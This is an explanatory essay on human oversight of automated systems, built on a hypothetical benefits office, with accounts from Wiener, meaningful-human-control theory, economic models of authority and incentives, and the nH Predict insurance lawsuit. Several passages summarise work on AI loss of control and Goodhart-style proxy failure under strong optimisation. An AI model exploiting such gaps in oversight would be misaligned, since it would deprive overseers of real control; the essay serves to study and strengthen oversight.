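# Human oversight of optimised systems: nominal authority and effective control

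## What is the difference between being in charge of a system and controlling it?

Human oversight is the practice of having people watch what an automated system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, airlines, armies and welfare agencies all rely on it. Research on it draws on cybernetics (the science of control and communication in living things and machines), the psychology of pilots and plant operators, the philosophy of responsibility and, more recently, the debate over autonomous weapons. An organisation can put a person in charge of a machine and require their signature on everything it produces, yet that person may have no practical way of changing what the machine does. This problem recurs throughout the literature.

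Someone who signs every output of a system and changes almost none of them may or may not control it. The signer may read everything and rarely object because the system is nearly always right, or may read nothing. Counting signatures or changes does not distinguish these cases, because the counts would be similar in both. That requires evidence of whether the signer would notice a wrong output and correct it in time, a situation that has mostly not arisen.

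In a hypothetical benefits office, software issues 600 recommendations on claims each working day, 300 to pay and 300 to refuse. Thirty of the 600 (5%) are wrong. One reviewer signs all 600 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. A full review, in which she opens the file, checks the evidence against the rules and reaches her own view, takes 12 minutes, so she could do 40 in a day if she did nothing else. Under the office's rules, no recommendation takes effect without her signature and she may change any of them, so on paper she decides 600 claims a day.

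The office is an optimised system, meaning a system, together with the organisation running it, that someone has built or tuned to score well on a stated measure, such as cases handled per hour. The rewarded quantity is the optimisation target. The reviewer is the overseer, the person whose job is to watch, approve or stop the system. She holds nominal authority, the formal right to approve, change or stop what the system does, whether or not anyone can use it. Effective control is the ability to notice when an action of the system needs changing and to change it before the harm is done. Oversight is the activity of watching a system's work and stepping in when needed, and it gives effective control only under certain conditions. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from what the system recommended or did.

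Writers on the subject describe the overseer's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, as the reviewer does. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can interrupt it. In the office, the software would pay or refuse on its own while the reviewer followed on a screen. A person over the loop (some writers prefer "above") doesn't handle individual cases but decides which ones the software may handle, under what rules, and whether to keep using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks control from inside the loop as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to approve. It recommends mixing the positions according to the stakes, so that a person enters the loop only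 for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable groups.

A person's position in the loop determines when they may act, but it doesn't ensure that they will know enough or have enough time to do so. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* criticises the military practice of requiring an operator somewhere in the "kill chain" because the operator gets limited information and little time, and picks up biases from the way the machine presents its findings. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), oversight fails less because people are removed than because they are kept in a process that makes scrutiny impossible. They may move too fast, be unable to see the underlying data, or work for an institution that rewards speed over checking. With 48 seconds per claim, the reviewer is in at least one of these situations.

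### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* gave that field its name, described the gap between authority and control at the end of the 1950s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine does not necessarily remain open to human interference and to a change of policy. Many people thought it must, because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. Wiener rejected that premise, but his case against the conclusion does not depend on rejecting it.

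1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people do.
2. People may be able to understand, sooner or later, every element of a machine they have built. Nothing guarantees that they will do so in less time than the machine needs to finish its task.
3. Criticism that arrives after the task is over cannot change how the task went.
4. So a machine can be open to human criticism in theory while that criticism has no effect in practice.

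Wiener gives the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver can take in what is happening and brake. The driver has every right to stop the car, and the brake works, but the driver reacts too slowly to have what Wiener called "effective control".

Wiener also pointed out that human action depends on feedback, which matters more for offices than for cars. A person senses how things stand, acts, and senses the result, so losing the ability to sense can be as disabling as losing the ability to act. He compared this to neurological illness. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because the brain does not receive signals from the muscles and tendons about the body's position. Similarly, people in charge of a machine may have the means to change its course but lack the information that would lead them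 to consider doing so. In the benefits office, a reviewer who can change any recommendation but cannot see the claimant's file has this problem, while one who spots the mistake after the payment system has closed for the day has the information but can no longer act on it.

Wiener retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to show how the two failures combine. The boy sets a broom to carrying water and is close to drowning when his master returns. Wiener observed that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before finding it, even though the charm would have worked.

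In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner programs the factory for maximum productivity, and it may bankrupt him with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is the most instructive of Wiener's examples because nothing in it is fast. The owner could have switched the machinery off on any morning. His intervention window, the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the point at which nobody can undo its effects, may well have lasted for months, but he learned of the unsold bottles more slowly than they accumulated. The important comparison is therefore between the time a harm takes and the time people need to learn of it and respond. Wiener likewise wrote that trouble of this sort arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

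Wiener also thought that automation tends to bring on the ataxia. When a machine is programmed to work out its own policy, its designer and operator both lose an effective understanding of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. The checkers programs of the day could learn to beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener took this to mean that their maker no longer had completely effective control over them.

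The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will (the passage is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that, unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or derive from them. This has some force against Wiener's view of the originality of machines, but it doesn't answer his argument about control. Every bottle in the bankrupt factory followed from an instruction the owner had given, and whether the factory had intentions makes no difference to how quickly he heard about the stock.

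Writers on current AI systems describe the same two failures. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), argues that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or gets involved after the change that mattered.

### What the overseer needs

Wiener identified two ways of failing. The most usable list of what success requires is in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a joint work by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define human oversight as the supervision of a system by one or more people who, as a rule, have the authority to change how it runs or what results from it. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to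 do that reliably. They conclude that an oversight person is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. What counts as sufficient varies: someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while an admissions officer using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. Options that are merely unattractive still count, so a worker who could halt a whole production line on a whim has real power despite having good reason not to use it.

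An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. This knowledge need not be complete. A reviewer who does not know how the software weighs its inputs can still notice that it has left out a medical certificate. But she has to see the certificate, and in the benefits office that depends largely on having the 12 minutes. Time pressure can also reduce causal power. If an output can be overwritten only for a split second, the overseer may know exactly what to do and still fail to press the button in time.

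In this scheme, a person has self-control if they can choose any course of action that the situation offers and then follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep and intoxication take self-control away, and the job itself can too. For example, a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles has so little to respond to that any normal mind would wander. The employer has designed a task that people cannot do, so this happens without anyone being negligent.

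Last, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A racist who supervises an admissions system and overturns its results wherever it ranks people of colour highly may have the power, knowledge and self-control, but is still not a safeguard. More ordinary conflicts do similar damage, as when a personnel manager must both prevent unfair rejections and invite only the strongest candidates to interview.

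The authors compress the result into a formula: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. The formula has an uncomfortable corollary for the benefits office. If the reviewer lacks any one of those three with respect to the 30 wrong recommendations, then she is not morally responsible for them, although her signature is on every one. (The authors caution against reading this straight across into law, where definitions of responsibility vary.)

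The scheme has limits, most of which its proposers admit. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because a factory and a court need different things. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so calling an overseer effective means effective enough for the setting, and the proposers leave open how much is enough. In many cases, only experiments could settle which working conditions affect which of the four requirements. The list has still proved useful; *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts it to work out what an overseer's screen should provide.

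### Tracking and tracing

A second account grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations discussions, but it still has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that a person's presence in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. The person may influence some part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may do no more than press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

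They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition is that a system should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, where "system" takes in the people and the interfaces as well as the software. The idea comes partly from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people answer for what they do when the process behind their decision is sensitive to reasons. The rest comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's view, to know something is to hold a true belief that follows the facts: one would not hold it if it were false, and would still hold it if it were true in somewhat different circumstances. Carried over to the benefits office, tracking comes to a pair of conditionals:

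- If the claimant were entitled to the benefit, the office would pay.
- If the claimant were not entitled, the office would refuse.

Both have to hold over a good range of possible claims, including claims that nobody has yet made, and this is what separates tracking from a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An office could likewise get a year of claims right for a reason unrelated to entitlement, and nobody would find out until the claims changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can meet the condition if it reaches a reasonable threshold of reliability for its purpose, but they do not say whether a 5% error rate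 would be acceptable.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who was in a position to answer for it. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, that person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does. The standard illustration is the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier, sober decision to drink. With machines, the outcome may trace back to several people. A pilot ought to check in advance that the cockpit will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and later finds that he cannot override the collision-avoidance system, the failure traces back to him, but if he did check and relied on engineers and inspectors who had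 not done their work, it traces back to them.

An organisation cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily declaring someone responsible, because that person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act. Kozlovski makes this point about the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case in which both tracing and tracking failed, involving a ration shop in India that used Aadhaar, the national identity system. When the shop denied someone food, the system was not tracking the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

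### Control before the event and oversight after it

Neither of these accounts gives much weight to when a human acts, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, base their whole scheme on it. They define control as operational action taken before or during a system's work to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. They borrow the contrast from research on company boards, where one writer defined control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and another described oversight as monitoring what others do without doing things directly.

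In the benefits office, a software rule that blocks any refusal while a document is missing is a form of control. So is the reviewer's signature, if she uses it to exercise judgment. A later audit of the files and a right of appeal are both forms of oversight. Manheim and Homewood allow for a borderline class, active oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong. They insist that preventive oversight always needs some control behind it, because noticing a fault prevents nothing unless someone can act on it. Oversight after the event can be enough where errors are easy to reverse, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent transfer and takes the money back. They argue that the basic requirement for every kind of oversight is the ability to detect failures.

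The boundary between being in charge of a system and controlling it depends partly on how one chooses to describe the system. An automated production line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine with separate oversight of its products, or as a single system of people and machinery with a human in the loop. Both descriptions fit the same production line. Managers should therefore state which risks the inspector is there to catch and how the arrangement catches them, since saying that a human is in the loop does not show that those risks are controlled.

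### Where the accounts disagree

Some of the disagreement is about words. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* takes meaningful oversight to require that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Manheim and Homewood would class much of this as control. Sterz and colleagues count intervening during operation, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting settings as oversight. These differences cause confusion when people lose track of them. An agency that promises "oversight" may mean an appeal that takes four months, which is quite different from having a person who can stop a wrong refusal before the claimant's rent is due.

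A more serious dispute concerns where control resides. For Sterz and colleagues, it belongs to a person and depends on whether that person meets the four requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute it to the whole arrangement. They say a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons, so long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of some other people, such as its designers or legislators. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this view with engineering, where control means above all a causal connection between controller and machine. Meaningful human control rests mainly on how well the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar position from safety engineering. It argues that nobody needs to approve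 every action by hand if limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses preserve the ability to constrain the system when conditions change.

On this wider view, the benefits office could be under human control even if its reviewer controls nothing, provided the software applied the law as the legislature meant it. That seems right, and it helps correct the habit of adding a reviewer and considering the problem solved. But the software gets 30 claims a day wrong, and someone has to be able to find that out and act on it. If the office has told the public that the reviewer does this, it matters whether she can.

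The accounts also disagree about motives. Sterz and colleagues require good intentions, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a system may be under meaningful human control and pursue bad goals. A well-informed saboteur with a working override clearly controls the system but is useless as a safeguard. Both can be true because effective control is an ability, and a safeguard also depends on how the person uses that ability. An office that relies on effective control should therefore check the person's motives too.

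*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the rest. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, which is close to Wiener's feedback, but it does not require control over the AI itself. Control is also relative to a person or group and to a level of goal, so we can say whether there is human control only after specifying whose control, and of what. In the benefits office, a director whose goal is to clear 600 claims a day is in control. The reviewer, if her goal is 600 correct decisions, is not, and a claimant who wants the right answer by Friday has even less control.

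### Three hard cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases where the visible record misleads.

A competent overseer may never need to override the system. Suppose an office receives 40 recommendations a day from software that has made no mistakes all month, and a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each file. A colleague signs another 40 faultless recommendations a day without opening a file. Both have an override rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes, of zero. On almost any of the accounts, only the first reviewer has control. She meets the four requirements of Sterz and colleagues, and if a claim were wrong, her office would respond to that fact. The month's paperwork doesn't show this difference. The good results aren't evidence of her control either, because they would have been the same without her, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by a foregone conclusion.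 To tell the two reviewers apart, someone would have to slip a few known mistakes into their work, a procedure called a seeded error test.

This defence does not work for the larger office. Thirty of its 600 daily recommendations are wrong, so a reviewer who changes nothing misses 30 errors a day. A low override rate is ambiguous only when the system's error rate is unknown.

The next overseer has a stop button but no information about individual claims. Her screen shows how many claims the software has processed, and the button halts all of them. She has ample causal power but no epistemic access, a clear case of Wiener's ataxia. If she never presses the button, 30 wrong decisions go out each day. If she presses it in the morning, she stops those 30 but also holds up 570 correct decisions, or 19 for every mistake. She has no third option, because she cannot tell which decisions are wrong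 and the button cannot stop a single claim. A benefits office also cannot halt everything for long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. More screens would not necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) holds that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that human can see into the loop independently, and a summary that the software writes about its own work is hardly independent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find the office as a whole under control through its designers, but they could not credit that control to the overseer.

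The last case is an overseer who overrides at random. Suppose the reviewer in the larger office changes one recommendation in twenty, chosen at random. She will make about 30 overrides a day, which equals the number of mistakes, so she will seem well calibrated to a manager who looks only at the totals. But on average, only 1.5 of the 30 overrides correct a mistake, while 28.5 turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The other 28.5 mistakes go through, so her overrides increase the number of wrong decisions from 30 a day to 57.

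The general rule is short. If the software errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer reverses a random share *p* of its yes-or-no recommendations, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *e*)*p* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

The added term is positive whenever *e* is below one half, so random overriding makes matters worse unless the software is wrong more often than it is right. Overriding the software is no better a sign that the overseer controls it than leaving it alone is.

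Changing decisions by rolling a die is less far-fetched than it sounds. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who deliberately overwrite outputs to feel needed. Such a person would fail their condition on intentions, while someone who guesses honestly because they have no time to read would fail the one on epistemic access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from an expert seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, excludes both on results, because it requires effective oversight to reduce the occurrence and severity of harms and counts the harms that human intervention introduces. The tracking condition also fails, because nothing about the claimant explains the change. The tracing condition may still hold. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome and cannot blame the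 coin. The reviewer who rolls a die is likewise fully responsible for the outcome but has no real control over whether it is right.

Overrides cannot always be scored as right or wrong. Kozlovski objects that the literature on meaningful human control has said little about cases where the relevant reasons, once weighed, do not favour a single answer. For example, two careful reviewers might decide a discretionary hardship payment differently without either making a mistake. An override in such a case would neither correct an error nor introduce one. We stipulated that 30 recommendations in the invented office were wrong, but in a real office some cases would have no agreed answer to check against.

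## How do the goals a system is optimised for take control from the person in charge?

The reviewer in the benefits office can lose control without anything breaking. An office that wants more decisions for the same money will try to use less of her time. A full review of every file would need fifteen reviewers, and the office pays for one. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* says that the marginal cost of a machine output may be very low, while answering for it properly takes attention to the particular case. Organisations respond by keeping up the appearance of responsibility, usually through human review. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* adds that people who demand more oversight tend to assume a malfunction, although many troubling outcomes come from systems working as designed, after someone earlier in the process has chosen the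 objectives and trade-offs.

Suppose the supplier tuned the office's software to reproduce the decisions in the office's old files, and headquarters judges the office by claims closed per day. The software, the office and the reviewer are then each judged by a measure that does not improve when the reviewer spends 12 minutes on a full review of one doubtful claim. In that time she could have signed fifteen claims at 48 seconds each.

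| | What counts as success | Effect of one full review |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Agreement with past decisions | None, since the tuning is over |
| Office | Claims closed per day, at low cost and with little risk of blame | Fourteen fewer claims closed |
| Reviewer | 600 signatures by the end of the day | Fourteen signatures short |

Nobody here acts in bad faith. The claimant, who wants the right answer, simply doesn't set any of the measures.

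### Formal and real authority

An economic model of this situation appears in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

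In the model, the two of them must choose one project from several that look alike at the outset. Her favourite would bring her a profit of *B*, his would bring him a benefit of *b*, and for each of them at least one project would be a disaster. By making an effort, she learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. He does the same with probability *e* (which here is not an error rate). On average his favourite is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. There are three possible outcomes:

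1. With probability *E* she is informed, and picks her own favourite.
2. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* she is uninformed and he is informed. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it.
3. With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows anything, and they do nothing.

If her effort costs her *g*(*E*), her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

When she accepts a proposal she knows nothing about, she is rubber-stamping it, and in the model this is the sensible choice. His proposal is worth something to her on average, whereas overruling him blindly would risk the disaster. The same is true in the benefits office, where overriding the software at random adds to the mistakes. A reviewer who has not read the file therefore does best to sign it, which leaves the software to decide the claim.

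The office's numbers go straight into the model. The reviewer can form her own view of at most 40 claims in 600, so *E* is at most 6.7%. The software always has a recommendation, so *e* is 1. It therefore decides at least

(1 − 40/600) × 1 = 560/600,

or about 93% of claims. The true share is higher, because 40 full reviews would fill her day and leave no time to sign the rest. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the files, she will find 2 of the 30, and the other 28 will go out over her signature. A reviewer with a good nose for suspicious files might choose her 40 better and find more, but the software would still decide the other 560. One simplification counts in her favour. People in the model know everything or nothing, while a real reviewer learns something in 48 seconds, such as that a page is missing.

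How hard the superior looks depends on what she stands to gain. She chooses *E* so that

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where the left side is the value of being slightly more likely to know and the right side is what that costs her. If we count an unread recommendation in the office as worth 0.95 of a correct decision, the bracket comes to 0.05, so reading a file gains on average a twentieth of what a right decision is worth. If the supplier improved the software to 99% accuracy, the gain would fall to a hundredth, and a reviewer who weighed her effort this way would read fewer files. She would then miss a larger share of the mistakes that remained.

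Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the superior keeps formal authority. One is overload, when the superior has too many people or activities to supervise. Another is urgency, since a short deadline leads to a cursory investigation. Good performance measurement has the same effect, because a superior who can reward results has less reason to examine proposals. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the corporate office gave the mature businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to reward. Similarly, a manager whose dashboard shows 95% accuracy has less reason to examine what the system proposes.

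In the model, the superior loses control but gains initiative, because a human subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, which makes their promise not to interfere credible. Software does not try harder when nobody checks it, so the benefits office saves wages by giving up control but gets none of the extra initiative that made this worthwhile in the model.

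### Working beside a machine that is usually right

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rework the model for AI, and they do not cast the AI as the subordinate. It takes over the superior's own inquiries, finding her best project with probability *E* and at no cost in effort. The human is still the subordinate, and the question becomes how hard he will work beside the machine. If the AI has the final say, he chooses his effort so that

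(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

His work counts only when the AI has found nothing, so he does less of it as the AI improves. Giving him the final say changes the left side to (1 − *βE*)*b*, where *β* is the share of his benefit *b* that he would still get from the superior's favourite project. He then works at least as hard as before, since he can insist on his own choice, but his effort still falls as the AI improves. Athey and her co-authors call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

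A simple case shows what this can cost. Let effort *e* cost the human *e*²/2 and set *b* to 1, so that under the AI's authority he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. An AI that succeeds half the time then halves his effort. If his aims agree completely with the firm's, the firm's payoff, as a share of *B*, is

*E* + (1 − *E*)².

That comes to 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 1 again only with a perfect AI. A firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, because staff who cannot rely on it will investigate for themselves. It may also prefer an AI biased towards options its staff dislike, so that they work to keep the AI from deciding. Athey and colleagues call these designs "unreliable" and "antagonistic" AI, respectively.

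These theoretical results are not based on data, and they depend on how quickly human effort responds. Conditions in the basic model are also easier than in the benefits office. The model's AI either finds the superior's best project or recommends nothing, so it never recommends a wrong one, although the human has to choose his effort before he knows which has happened. The office's software issues its 30 wrong recommendations in the same form as the 570 right ones. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. In a related model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, people delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved those decisions.

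### Paying for what someone can count

So far the reviewer has neglected files because reading them gains her little. Her employer can make matters worse by how it pays her. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Their answer was that most jobs have several parts, and that pay for one part draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores had made this argument, fearing that teachers would drop curiosity and clear writing to drill what the tests covered. (In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating.)

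Two tasks are enough to show the mechanism. Say that the reviewer spends *s* minutes of her day signing and *q* minutes reflecting. The office pays her a fixed wage *w*, plus *a* for each minute of signing and *c* for each minute of reflection. The strain of the day, *C*, depends only on the total time she works. She is left with

*w* + *as* + *cq* − *C*(*s* + *q*).

An extra minute of signing gains her *a* − *C*′, and an extra minute of reflection gains her *c* − *C*′, where *C*′ is the strain of an extra minute. The strain is the same for both, so she will divide her time between them only if *a* equals *c*. The office can count signatures but cannot observe reflection, so *c* is zero. If *a* is positive, however small, she therefore spends no time on reflection (*q* = 0).

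If the office sets *a* to zero as well, she has no reason to prefer signing, and will reflect as much as she finds worthwhile. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the measure of output is accurate and the worker responds strongly to money. In general, they find that the harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other duty that competes for the same attention. They also conclude that an employer should, where possible, give the easily measured duties to one person and the rest to another. The benefits office instead asks one person both to keep the queue moving and to decide when it should stop.

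A tiny difference in pay wouldn't make real reviewers switch from all reflection to none. Professional pride works like a positive *c* that the employer doesn't have to pay, and some people will keep reading files even when it puts them at a disadvantage. The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that a minute of signing is as tiring as a minute of thought. Under more realistic assumptions, the incentive to sign rather than think is weaker but still present, and a threat of discipline for missing a quota creates the same incentive as a bonus. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) likewise argues that productivity targets, incentives and approval from above make it rational for officials in public agencies to defer to a system. On his account, the workplace helps produce automation bias, the tendency to accept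 an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

### Why nobody simply adds judgement to the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the main reason to doubt that rewarding good judgement directly would solve the problem. It holds that a measure of something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they are under pressure to raise the measure. In an office without a quota, the number of claims closed may be a fair sign of how well the office serves claimants, because staff mostly close claims by resolving them. Under a quota, closing a claim without resolving it raises the number just as much and takes less time, so the number keeps rising after the service has started to get worse.

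*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two gaps between what a developer wants and what a trained system does. First, the written objective only approximates the developer's real aim, because high-level goals are hard to express in exact mathematics. Second, the system doesn't perfectly meet even the written objective, because its capacity, data and training time are limited. The paper argues that under strong optimisation these gaps can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen. From this it predicts an irreversible loss of control over general-purpose AI, but that prediction needs further premises about how capable systems would behave. The case of a benefits office depends only on the more modest point that a system can agree with past decisions without giving people what the law entitles them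 to.

Contextual judgement is especially hard to write down, because much of it is noticing things that matter but that nobody thought to record. Suppose the software refuses a claimant who missed a deadline while in hospital. The office can add a field for hospital stays, but the next claimant missed hers because she was nursing a dying parent, and the one after that because the office had sent the letter to an old address. Each new field covers only the kind of case that prompted it, whereas a reviewer with time to read would have recognised all three excuses as good without a list.

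Measuring a reviewer's judgement also takes about as long as exercising it. To assess whether she decided well, somebody equally competent has to open the file and spend the same 12 minutes on it. An office that will not allow that time once is unlikely to allow it twice, and it will look for a quicker measure, such as how many of its decisions are reversed on appeal. An appeal does involve a second reader, but this measure covers only the people who appeal, and they may be very few.

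### The nH Predict case

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth involves both problems, the missing appeals and a target that leaves staff no room for judgement. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and UnitedHealth is defending the suit, so the plaintiffs' allegations, other people's reports and the court's decisions should be kept separate.

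The allegations date from November 2023, when Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the complaint accused the insurer of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people. According to the article, the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was complete, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint also alleges that the company knew that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

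The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit and is based on the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. Out of 10,000 denials, the alleged figures imply that 20 patients appealed and 18 won. Nobody outside the company reconsidered the other 9,980, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. If the figures are right, a wrong denial would cost very little to an insurer that paid attention only to reversals.

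Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline whatever the patient's doctor thought. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the company applied the target to the average of a caseload, an employee with 100 such patients could have added 20 days in total, and one patient who needed three more weeks would have used up the whole margin. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the reward for independent judgement would then be negative, since any disagreement large enough to help a patient would count against the employee. Potter also cites federal investigators, who found that plans reversed 97% of appealed denials of nursing-facility requests that naviHealth had processed.

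The court has not established that the allegations are true. The suit has survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) described a ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The plaintiffs may obtain documents showing how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused their requests for financial data on the tool's benefits and for records of naviHealth's employee incentives. The incentive records would best show whether the reported target governed what employees did.

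### Do reviewers turn into checkers?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that people who verify AI outputs under pressure end up doing a different job from the one they were assigned. Because AI produces work faster, organisations raise the quotas and shorten the time limits of the doctors, engineers or lawyers who check it. The checkers no longer have time to form their own view, so they look at whether the output has the expected features and formatting, and they aim to empty the queue. Managers see work flowing smoothly and raise the quotas again. Sarma calls this the "Convergence Crisis", because the humans come to resemble the optimiser they are supposed to supervise. Sarma thinks the problem began before AI, since management by metrics had long been eroding professional reflection.

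Sarma offers no new data, but the first part of her argument has a sound basis, since it is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. She goes further than they do by claiming that the ability itself declines. In their model, a reviewer would start thinking again once her employer scrapped the bonus, but on Sarma's account she might have forgotten how. Spatola gives this some support, reporting from his own research that people who adapt to highly automated work gradually lose some of their capacity to resist conformity and detect errors. Sarma is inconsistent about whether the loss is permanent. She writes that a reviewer may become unable to halt at all, but also that institutional redesign can restore the capacity.

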